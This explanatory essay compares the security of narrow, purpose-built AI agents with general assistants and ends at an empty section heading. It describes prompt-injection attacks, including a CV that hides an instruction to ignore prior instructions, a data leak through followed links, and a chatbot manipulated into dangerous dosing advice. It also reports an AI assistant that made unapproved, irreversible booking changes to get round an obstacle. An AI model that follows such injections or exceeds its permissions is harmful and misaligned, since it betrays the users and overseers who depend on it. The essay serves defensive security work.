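# Do narrow, purpose-built AI agents fail more safely than general assistants?

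## What the claim says and what it means to fail safely

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software. Its tools are the functions it can call, such as reading a file, sending an email or changing a database record. Many security researchers advise organisations to build narrow agents, each with one job and a set of tools fixed by its designers. Some propose replacing general assistants, which take on any task a user brings, with application-specific agents. The reasoning is that any agent may at some point make a serious mistake or come under an attacker's control, and a narrow one can do less harm when that happens.

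A company might run a bot that answers staff questions from one folder of policy documents. The bot can only open those files and reply to the person who asked. If someone tricks it, the likely result is a wrong answer about parental leave. An employee might instead use a general assistant like OpenClaw, an open-source program that people connect to their messaging apps. The employee might give it access to their email, their files and a command line, a text interface that can start any program on the machine. The same trick could then delete years of correspondence or send messages to customers in the employee's name. Both systems could run on the same model, but they have different permissions, meaning what the surrounding system lets the agent read, change or send, whatever text the model produces. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage a compromised component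 can do with its permissions.

### Why prompt injection persists

The trick is usually a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. An indirect injection arrives in material that the agent reads while working. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that tells a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model may obey that line even though the recruiter meant the CV only as data.

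Engineers have fixed this confusion before in other systems. Callers could once control the telephone network by whistling the right tones, because commands and voices shared a line. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes the fix, a redesigned switching system, standard in the 1980s, that carried commands on a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers now pass the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so the database cannot run them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison says he named prompt injection after SQL injection.

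David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people. A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and the stranger's CV are both part of that sequence, and there is no separate channel for commands. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never get rid of prompt injection the way they dealt with SQL injection.

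Developers label each passage with its source (the user, a tool, the model's own reasoning) and train models to take the labels into account. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well this works inside the model. The researchers trained classifiers to identify a passage's label from the model's internal activations, using identical text under every label so that the classifiers couldn't rely on the wording. They then tested passages whose style contradicted their label. In gpt-oss-20b, when text labeled as the user's was written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an 85% probability that it was reasoning and 2% that it was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion about the source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

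Some agents have since become much harder to fool. In August 2026 Willison discussed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The models ran in a mode of the coding agent Claude Code that screens actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such screening could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a second package, which then steals the data itself. A low failure rate also protects less against a determined attacker than against chance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that if a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can run an optimiser to search for the exceptions.

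David C therefore advises designers to assume that whoever controls the text may control the tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software that works the same way whatever the model writes. He also recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text while it processes that text. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's permissions.

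### Three meanings of "narrow"

The word covers three separate properties, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

"Narrow" can mean having few permissions. The policy bot is narrow in this sense, even if its model can also write poetry and Python. The surrounding software enforces the limit, so it still holds after an attacker has taken over the model's output.

"Narrow" can mean that a model is trained for one task and has little skill at anything else. Such a model may be unable to carry out an elaborate attack for someone. But if the program around it holds an administrator's password, a single bad output can still do a lot of damage.

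"Purpose-built" can also mean bespoke code, written for one organisation or user, who must then maintain it. Bespoke code can leave out features the owner does not need, which shrinks the attack surface (the points at which an attacker can reach the system). But it has no vendor to issue repairs, and few outsiders look for its bugs.

The idea of dividing AI up by task predates today's agents. Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could take the form of many bounded services, with agents as one class of product among them.

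### Five questions about failure

To fail safely is to limit the harm when something goes wrong, by stopping, by asking for help or by being unable to do more. Five questions turn this into a comparison that evidence can settle:

1. How often does the agent fail?
2. How much damage can it do when it fails?
3. Does anyone notice?
4. Does it stop, or does it improvise?
5. How soon does someone repair it?

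An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Cutting an agent's permissions directly limits the damage it can do, but may not make its mistakes any rarer. Custom code affects repair most, because the owner has to find the staff and time to fix it.

Improvising can look like success. In August 2026, for example, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, commented on a case that ABC News had reported, in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Nobody had attacked the assistant. It met an obstacle and had enough access to get around it instead of reporting back.

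Computer scientists had worked out much of this for ordinary software by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, including least privilege and fail-safe defaults. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege.

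Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. An allowlist, for example, permits only the items on a fixed list, such as web domains or commands. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle partly by the effects of designers' mistakes. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone who should get in, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let someone through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

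### The arithmetic of splitting up

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company has ten data stores. It can give all ten to one general assistant with a 2% chance of being compromised each year, or give one each to ten narrow agents, each with a 5% chance. The narrow agents' rate is higher because ten small systems may get less testing and patching than one flagship product. In either case, a compromise loses every store held by the compromised system.

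The expected loss is the number of stores multiplied by the chance of losing each one. For the general assistant that is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 stores a year, and for the narrow agents 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Expected stores lost per year | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general assistant, 2% | 0.2 | 2% | 2% |
| Ten narrow agents, 5% each, independent | 0.5 | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
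| Ten narrow agents, 2% each, independent | 0.2 | 18% | about 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Ten narrow agents, 5% each, always failing together | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |

On average the narrow agents lose two and a half times as much, but they rarely lose many stores at once. If failures are independent, the chance of losing three or more stores in the same year is just over 1%. Average losses are equal when each narrow agent is as likely to be compromised as the general assistant, here 2%, regardless of the number of stores. Above that point, the choice depends on how much worse it is to lose all ten stores together than to lose ten separately. Losing them together can be much worse, because a thief with both a person's email and their bank records can do things that would be impossible with only one of them.

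Actual rates of compromise vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. All 200 injection attempts failed in a constrained coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. These results give some reason to think a confined agent can beat the break-even point, although the two settings differed in more than the breadth of the job.

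The tiny probabilities in the last column are correct only if the agents are compromised independently, which isn't the case when they share a platform. If all ten agents run on one vendor's service and keep their passwords in one place, whoever breaks into the service gets everything. A 1% yearly chance of such a break-in raises the risk of total loss from one in ten trillion to at least 1%, half that of the general assistant. In the extreme case, shown in the bottom row, the narrow agents are worse than the general assistant on every measure. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles was to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a potential path for information between them. Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so one well-made injection may work on all ten.

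### The lethal trifecta

The example assumes that whenever an agent is hijacked, its data store is lost, which is too pessimistic for some narrow agents. Willison calls three capabilities the "lethal trifecta" because together they let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker plants instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft cannot happen, however readily the model follows planted instructions.

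Suppose that six of the ten narrow agents cannot send data out. An attacker could still hijack them at the same 5% rate, but only the other four could leak data, so the expected theft falls to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 stores, the same as for the general assistant. With seven such agents, it falls below that. Removing a capability from a general assistant is harder, because people use it to read what strangers send them, look things up in their own files and reply. It can be done, but it makes the assistant less useful. For example, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, restricts outbound network requests by fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement.

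An agent with a single job can still have all three parts of the trifecta. Willison points to a connector (code that links an agent to another service) for the software-hosting site GitHub. It supplied all three by itself, because it could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories and publish changes. Ways of sending data out are also easy to overlook, because loading an image from an attacker's website is enough to carry data there. Anthropic had limited its Claude chat assistant to web addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison recounted in July 2026 that the researcher Ayush Paul built a site of alphabetical links and got the assistant to follow them letter by letter, spelling out the user's name, home city and employer, before Anthropic closed the gap.

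Even if a hijacked agent can't send stolen data out, it can still delete records or give false answers if its permissions allow.

### What the security agencies advise

Official advice now favours narrow permissions. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that agents have only the privileges their task requires, and that in uncertain situations they stop by default and refer the matter to a human reviewer. The agencies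 add that dropping a low-value process may be better than automating it with an agent.

Several of the agencies' warnings concern agents that have one job and too much access, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking, or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a longer scenario, a company gives an agent that installs security patches write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both, deleting the evidence. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the agencies do not support them with incident counts or failure rates.

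The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. They warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can spread to the first. Splitting the work can also make errors harder to trace. In their example, several agents with limited scopes together approve an incorrect payment, and the fragmented logs make it hard to establish which agent caused the error.

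## Six designs for agents that can do only one job

An agent with almost no permissions is safe but may be useless, so designers need ways to restrict what untrusted text can do while still letting the agent do its work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs and applies them to ten kinds of agent. The researchers work at IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other companies and universities.

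The researchers argue that designers can secure application-specific agents today but not general-purpose ones. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences both rely on current language models. When an agent has one application, its designers can work out which actions the job needs and build software that rules out the rest.

All six designs follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The rule covers the agent's answers as well as its tools, because an answer can contain a link that sends private data to an attacker, or instructions that later mislead another agent.

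### The six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the designers write a list of permitted actions and the model only picks from it. A shop's chatbot might retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password-change page. The result goes straight to the customer and never back to the model, so an attacker gains nothing by hiding instructions in an order record. A customer's own message can still make the model pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for that customer to run.

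The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model see the results of its tool calls, but only after it has committed to a list of calls. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email John Doe, and the surrounding software refuses any others. An attacker who hides instructions in a meeting invitation can't make the assistant delete emails or write to someone else. But the assistant writes the email after reading the invitation, so the attacker can change what it says. John Doe might receive a false schedule, or a request to approve a payment, from his employee's real address.

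Replies to strangers are riskier still, because the stranger may be an attacker, who would then receive the reply. Hidden text in the attacker's email could make the assistant search for other sensitive information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

Suppose an agent using the map-reduce pattern has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. It gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can only answer yes or no to whether the file is one of those invoices. Another model, which never sees the rejected files, then writes and sends the email. An attacker can get a malicious file labelled as an invoice, but they could also do that by writing a fake invoice. The malicious file can't make the agent open or send other files.

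Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model plans and uses tools without reading untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the job is to find an email address in a document and write to it, the quarantined model finds the address and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model tells the software to send a message to that label without seeing the address, and the software fills it in on sending. Instructions in the document never reach the privileged model, but they can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the message will go there.

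In the code-then-execute pattern, which Google DeepMind's CaMeL system uses, the privileged model writes a whole program before any model reads untrusted text. Because a program can contain loops, it can handle a request to email all the user's regular collaborators about a holiday without knowing beforehand how many there are. For John Doe's schedule, the program has three lines: read the calendar, have a model without tools format the entries, and email the result to him. The attacker can still influence the email's wording, as with a simpler plan.

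The context-minimisation pattern deals with attacks in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to give a huge discount. To prevent this, the model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. Users can still influence the query. In a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets, for example, they could steer the search away from the warnings.

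### Five designs for a file assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider several designs for an assistant that finds and organises files. A user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, or to sort everything in the Downloads folder by category. The attacker controls the name or contents of at least one file.

The simplest design gives the model a command line. The model can attempt any of these tasks, but every file it reads could contain instructions that make it run an attacker's code. It might also delete a lot of files by mistake.

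Asking the user to approve each command keeps the assistant's abilities but takes up the user's time. Many people can't tell what a complicated command does, and an attacker can make a harmful one look innocent.

With an action selector, the model never reads the files, so the files can't hijack it. But the developers have to write every command in advance, and the assistant loses most of its ability to judge whether a document is about tax, which was the reason for using a language model.

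A fixed plan restores some of that flexibility. The assistant commits to a few commands before it reads anything, so it can't do tasks where the right command depends on what an earlier one found. The design also isn't secure, because a hijacked assistant can use just `find`, which searches for files, and `mv`, which moves them, to collect sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. `find` can also run code on the files it matches, so the researchers recommend giving agents a purpose-made search tool instead.

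The researchers think a combination of dual LLM and map-reduce is better. A controller that never reads file contents sends a separate copy of the model to look at each file. Each copy can only answer yes or no or pick a category from a fixed list, and the controller moves the files based on those answers. A malicious file can still end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect how any other file is handled. The assistant loses the ability to do tasks that can't be done one file at a time, such as deciding which of several drafts is the most complete.

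The assistant had the same job in all five designs, but the access an attacker could gain through it ranged from everything on the computer to a single file.

### Single-job agents without isolation

An agent limited to one topic can still be easy to hijack. In another of the case studies, a furniture shop wants its chatbot to discuss only furniture. The shop could use a topic classifier, a second model that checks whether each message is about furniture. But an attacker can ask about a sofa and add an unrelated request to the same message. Because the classifier labels the message as a whole, it may let both through.

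A booking assistant with a similar filter has a further weakness, because it reads descriptions that hotels supply. A description could tell it to book the expensive suite or to copy the guest's personal data into the comments field. The filter would not stop either instruction, because it checks only the user's message and both instructions are about booking.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, measured the effect of isolation on agents with one job. They built each of three agents twice, once in the usual way and once with a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text. That model can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list.

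| Agent's job | Tasks completed, usual design | Tasks completed, isolated | Attack success rate, usual design | Attack success rate, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping online | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings by email | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Having a single job did little to make the unprotected versions safer. The scheduling agent had only two actions, to reply or to end the conversation and book the meeting. It still sent private calendar entries to a stranger in 63% of the attacked conversations, because it could leak them just by replying.

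The isolation was possible because each agent had a single job. The researchers had to decide exactly what information each agent needed from the untrusted text. For shopping, the quarantined model turns every product review into two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. For scheduling, it turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots. It would be very hard to specify this information for an assistant that might get any task.

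This method works less well for bug reports. The quarantined model reduces each report to a few items, such as a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. The researchers needed considerable testing to find this format, and the isolated agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs. The method also can't detect false information, so a fake review can raise a product's score without containing any instructions.

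### Injections that stay on task

Most tests of prompt injection use goals unrelated to the user's request. A model may learn to reject those and still accept an injection that slightly changes the task it is already doing. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near-target injection.

The researchers create such attacks by starting from a legitimate task and its correct next step. A language model proposes variations that keep much of the correct step but make it wrong or harmful, and writes an instruction asking for each one. The researchers check that the variations are in fact wrong or harmful, then plant the instructions in material that the agent reads.

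In one task, a banking agent has to set up a recurring payment for the amount the user usually pays for Spotify, which is 50. A conventional injection contains an instruction to change the user's password. The near-target versions, hidden in the subject line of another transfer, contain instructions to start the payment a day late or to change the amount to 51.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on AgentDojo and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, while AgentDyn has longer tasks that force the agent to change its plan. They tried each type of attack three times at each place where the agent read planted text. The table shows the share of places where at least one attempt worked, as a range across the seven models.

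| Goal of the injection | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | 1.5–5.9% | 0–6.3% |
| An error in the task | 7.5–32.4% | 16.5–43.4% |
| A harm related to the task | 2.8–12.8% | 4.0–21.1% |

Training a model to resist injection did not reliably stop attacks that targeted its assigned task. On text tasks such as answering questions about a document, attacks that asked for an error in the answer succeeded 36.7% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which had this training, compared with 3.2% for attacks with unrelated goals.

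The size of the gap is uncertain for agents because the two kinds of attack had different success criteria. A near-target attack usually succeeded if the agent made the requested tool call, whereas an attack with an unrelated goal had to change the simulated environment. Many of the induced errors would also do little damage, such as a payment that starts a day late. And the model that wrote the attacks knew the user's request and the correct next step, which a stranger usually would not. A stranger could guess some of this if the agent is narrow, though, since anyone who writes to a refunds bot can guess that it is processing a refund.

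These results are evidence against relying on a topic limit. An instruction to pay 51 instead of 50 is about banking, so a filter that blocks only unrelated requests would let it through. A fixed set of tools helps only when the attack needs a tool outside the set. In one GitHub task, the user wanted to star a repository (a bookmark that also shows approval), and the injected instruction was to delete the repository first. An agent without a delete tool could not have obeyed. The banking agent, however, needs its payment tool, and the attack changes only the amount the agent enters.

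Gong and colleagues ran the agents without isolation, so their figures don't show how well the six patterns would resist these attacks. The patterns' design suggests mixed results. A plan could fix the payment's recipient in advance, because the user names the account, but the amount has to come from the transaction history. If a model reads the whole history to find it, the text in another transfer's subject line may change the answer, but that text has no effect if ordinary code looks up the last payment to Spotify and copies the amount.

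### What the proofs cover

Such details can determine whether a pattern prevents leaks at all. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) examines 25 small example agents using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each proof compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the attacker could also have learned from the reference agent. For example, if an assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that extracts the availability does not count as a leak, but one that extracts a password reset code does.

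Dongol's main result is a proof that no plan can leak data in this sense if the software revokes every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker does not time the agent's messages. Revoking the tools later is not enough, because if an agent reads an email and only then gives up its ability to send messages, an injected message can go out in between.

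The basic dual LLM pattern fails the test. A plan may give the quarantined model private data along with the attacker's email, then send the model's answer to the attacker. The injection can make the quarantined model put the private data into that answer, which the privileged model never processes. Software can prevent this by tagging every value that untrusted text may have influenced and refusing to send tagged values, but in Dongol's example that rule also blocked the legitimate reply.

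How well human approval protects the user also depends on what exactly the user approves. If the user approves one use of the email tool, an injected message can use up that approval before the intended message is sent. Approving the exact message prevents this, because the software then sends only that text, but an attacker who can time the reply may still learn whether the private data matched it.

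These proofs cover only leaks, so an agent that meets the standard could still delete files on an attacker's orders. An agent that refuses every tool call would also pass, so Dongol recommends checking separately that the agent can do its job. The method doesn't cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. Most general assistants work this way, so they lack this kind of guarantee, although it may still be possible to secure them.

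### The cost of isolation

Strict isolation can make an agent useless when the untrusted text contains the task. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 232 software bugs, with an instruction hidden in each bug report to create or delete a file. An ordinary agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and obeyed the hidden instruction 97.0% of the time. When the researchers split it into two agents and let nothing pass from the one that read the report to the one that changed the code, both figures fell to zero, because the second agent received neither the hidden instruction nor the description of the bug.

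The researchers then let the reading agent send hints of up to 100 characters. A detector screened each hint for injections, on the theory that an attacker needs more than 100 characters to hijack a strong model. The two agents fixed 62.5% of the bugs at about twice the cost of the ordinary agent, and the original attacks all failed. The researchers next designed an attack for this setup that made the reading agent copy out a short malicious hint. It succeeded in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. None of those 11 succeeded again when rerun five times each, so chance played a large part. But an attacker who can file many bug reports can try many times.

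Jacob and colleagues' isolated agent ran on the same model and fixed 45.0% of a slightly different set of bugs. Its restrictions rule out injected instructions by design, whereas Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. The restrictions made the agent roughly a third less useful on this job. Allowing short free-text hints recovered the loss but removed the guarantee.

Fixed plans work poorly when a task contains surprises. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, according to Li and colleagues, so an agent can score well there by sticking to its first plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* require a change, for example because the agent has to log in before it can check out. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of them without any defence. When it had to choose its tools at the start and could not add any later, it completed 8.3%, and with CaMeL it completed none. The tasks involve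 three applications on average, which is closer to a general assistant's work than to a narrow agent's. Fixed plans should cause far fewer failures in a job with predictable steps.

Planning ahead seems especially hard for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, since they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that, before seeing anything, writes branches for every situation it expects. A separate model locates buttons on the screen. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

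### Products that borrow from the patterns

Google has adapted the dual LLM idea for Chrome's AI agent, but changed the models' roles. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages directly, which Google acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable to indirect injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal. Google Cloud says that the critic sees only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly, and that Chrome also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task.

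This arrangement is more flexible than a fixed plan, but its safety depends on the critic's judgement. The critic should easily catch a hijacked planner that tries to open the user's bank account while shopping for shoes, but a near-target attack that picks the wrong shoes on the right website may look like an ordinary step of the task.

A narrower product stays closer to the original pattern. C1's *splitting ai agents to contain prompt injection* describes using separate privileged and quarantined agents for identity governance, the work of controlling which employees can use which company systems. When the agents can't finish a task, they hand it to a person. C1 regards any agent without this handover as unfit for real use.

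## Utah's prescription renewal chatbot

Since December 2025 an AI system has been renewing prescriptions for patients in Utah. It does only this job, and only for drugs on a fixed list. Its developer, Doctronic, also runs a public chatbot that answers health questions. In January 2026 security researchers manipulated that chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice. Doctronic replied that the same trick could not have produced a dangerous prescription, because ordinary software limits what the renewal system can order.

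### What the agreement allows

State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such rules for a company that wants to test a new service. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains Doctronic's terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The first renewals followed in December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

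The system may renew an existing prescription from a licensed clinician for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances, which include opioids such as OxyContin.

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs their pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It checks Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts holds a more recent prescription with a different dose, the system sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health, and the system decides whether to renew. It should refer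 anything complicated or contradictory to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

Doctors' supervision loosens in three phases. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review renewals afterwards, and after that they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) instead described the first phase as 250 decisions in each class of drug. The permitted list has at least nine classes, so that would require at least 2,250 advance reviews. It would also protect patients on less common drugs. If the count covers all drugs together, the system could finish the first phase with hundreds of blood pressure renewals and hardly any for blood thinners.

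The agreement names the measures for judging each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system has to reach. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported for the Associated Press that doctors were still reviewing every order in July 2026 and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

### What Mindgard found

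Mindgard, a London firm that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, examined Doctronic's public chatbot shortly after the pilot began. The chatbot accepted false medical guidance and repeated it as fact. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that the chatbot gave three times the usual OxyContin dose, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and spread false claims about vaccines. Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy called Doctronic's systems some of the easiest targets of his career.

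The chatbot gave the researchers June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, according to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026). A model needs a trusted source to check claims about rule changes after its cutoff, but the public chatbot accepted the user's version instead. The cutoff can also affect honest patients, because the model will lack any drug warning a regulator adds after that date unless the surrounding software supplies it. Doctronic says its own doctors write guidelines for its models to follow, so protection against outdated information depends on how quickly they update those guidelines.

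Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January. Two days later, it received an automated message saying the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish, and Doctronic closed the ticket a second time. The researchers said in March that the flaws were still there.

Doctronic and the state answered that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Utah patients use a website built for the renewal programme. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told MedCity News that the pilot system takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that his firm could not "prove or disprove" that a separate version of the chatbot existed.

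Mindgard's results therefore can't show whether the pilot's limits would hold under attack. The evidence that they would hold comes from Doctronic and the state. The agreement forbids the company to renew unlisted drugs but does not describe the software that prevents such renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It also concluded that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely, a weaker assurance than one about people trying to break the system.

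### Limits on actions and limits on words

If the pilot's software works as Doctronic describes, it would send nothing to the pharmacy even if someone talked the chatbot into promising a triple dose of OxyContin, because OxyContin is not on the permitted list. If a patient asked for a larger dose of a permitted drug, the software would compare the request with the existing prescription and refuse the change, whatever the chatbot had promised. Pavelle said that he could convince a chatbot to say red is green, but that this would not change what the rest of the code does.

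These are limits on actions, like the fixed list in the action-selector pattern. They don't restrict what the chatbot tells people. A patient who reads that a higher dose is safe may take extra pills from a bottle they already have. Someone who reads that the authorities have suspended a vaccine may cancel an appointment. No order goes to a pharmacy in either case, so the software never checks the drug list.

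A misleading note to a doctor can do more damage, because a doctor can prescribe more than the chatbot can. Axios reported that a malicious user could influence the medical summaries that Doctronic's system produces. If a summary gives the wrong dose or omits a side effect, a doctor who trusts it may write a prescription that the chatbot could not have issued. Pavelle said Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, whatever a generated note contains. That rule would stop its doctors from prescribing OxyContin because of a false note, but it does not cover an ordinary heart drug at the wrong dose.

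A doctor's review is also the pilot's main safeguard in its first phase. It works best if the doctor can see the original evidence, such as the photograph of the bottle and the pharmacy record, as well as the chatbot's account of it. Software could copy the drug, dose and dates into the note directly from the pharmacy record, so a manipulated model could not alter them. The patient's description of their symptoms is harder to protect, since the conversation with the chatbot may be the only record of it.

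Doctronic also has a second AI system, which it calls a "guardian", that monitors conversations and can step in if something looks unsafe. This can limit what the chatbot says as well as what it does, but it depends on another model's judgement, whereas a drug list applies the same way however persuasive the conversation was.

The renewal decision falls between the two kinds of limit. The list determines which drugs the system may renew, but whether it renews one for a particular patient depends largely on what the patient says. Someone who wants a renewal can deny having side effects, without manipulating the model. Patients can lie to human doctors too, and the ban on controlled substances removes the most obvious motive for lying. Pavelle said he doubts there is a large black market for statins, the common cholesterol drugs.

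### How often doctors agreed

Utah's Department of Commerce later released figures on the system's recommendations, which ACDIS, a professional association for clinical records specialists, summarises in *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for instance because the patient needed new blood tests. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew and 69% of the referrals. In a typical 100 cases, that works out as follows.

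| System's decision | Doctor's view | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal appropriate | 66 |
| Renew | More information needed first | 6 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral appropriate | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral overcautious | 9 |

The state described the system as generally overcautious and welcomed this in a new product. Overcautious referrals outnumbered premature recommendations by about nine to six, but the two errors have different consequences. An unnecessary referral takes a doctor's time and may delay the medicine. A premature recommendation does no harm as long as a doctor checks it first, but in the later phases the pharmacy could dispense the drug before anyone asked for the missing information.

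A doctor who wants more information before renewing a prescription does not necessarily consider the renewal dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Doctors also disagree among themselves. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, records that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other.

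A more serious weakness of the 91% figure is that the doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom or recorded the answer wrongly, the doctor could agree with its recommendation and both could be wrong. The reviewing doctors were also Doctronic employees, according to MedCity News.

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a higher figure, from a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study did not cover prescription renewals, and both of the company's chief executives were among its authors.

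### What happened to 2,317 requests

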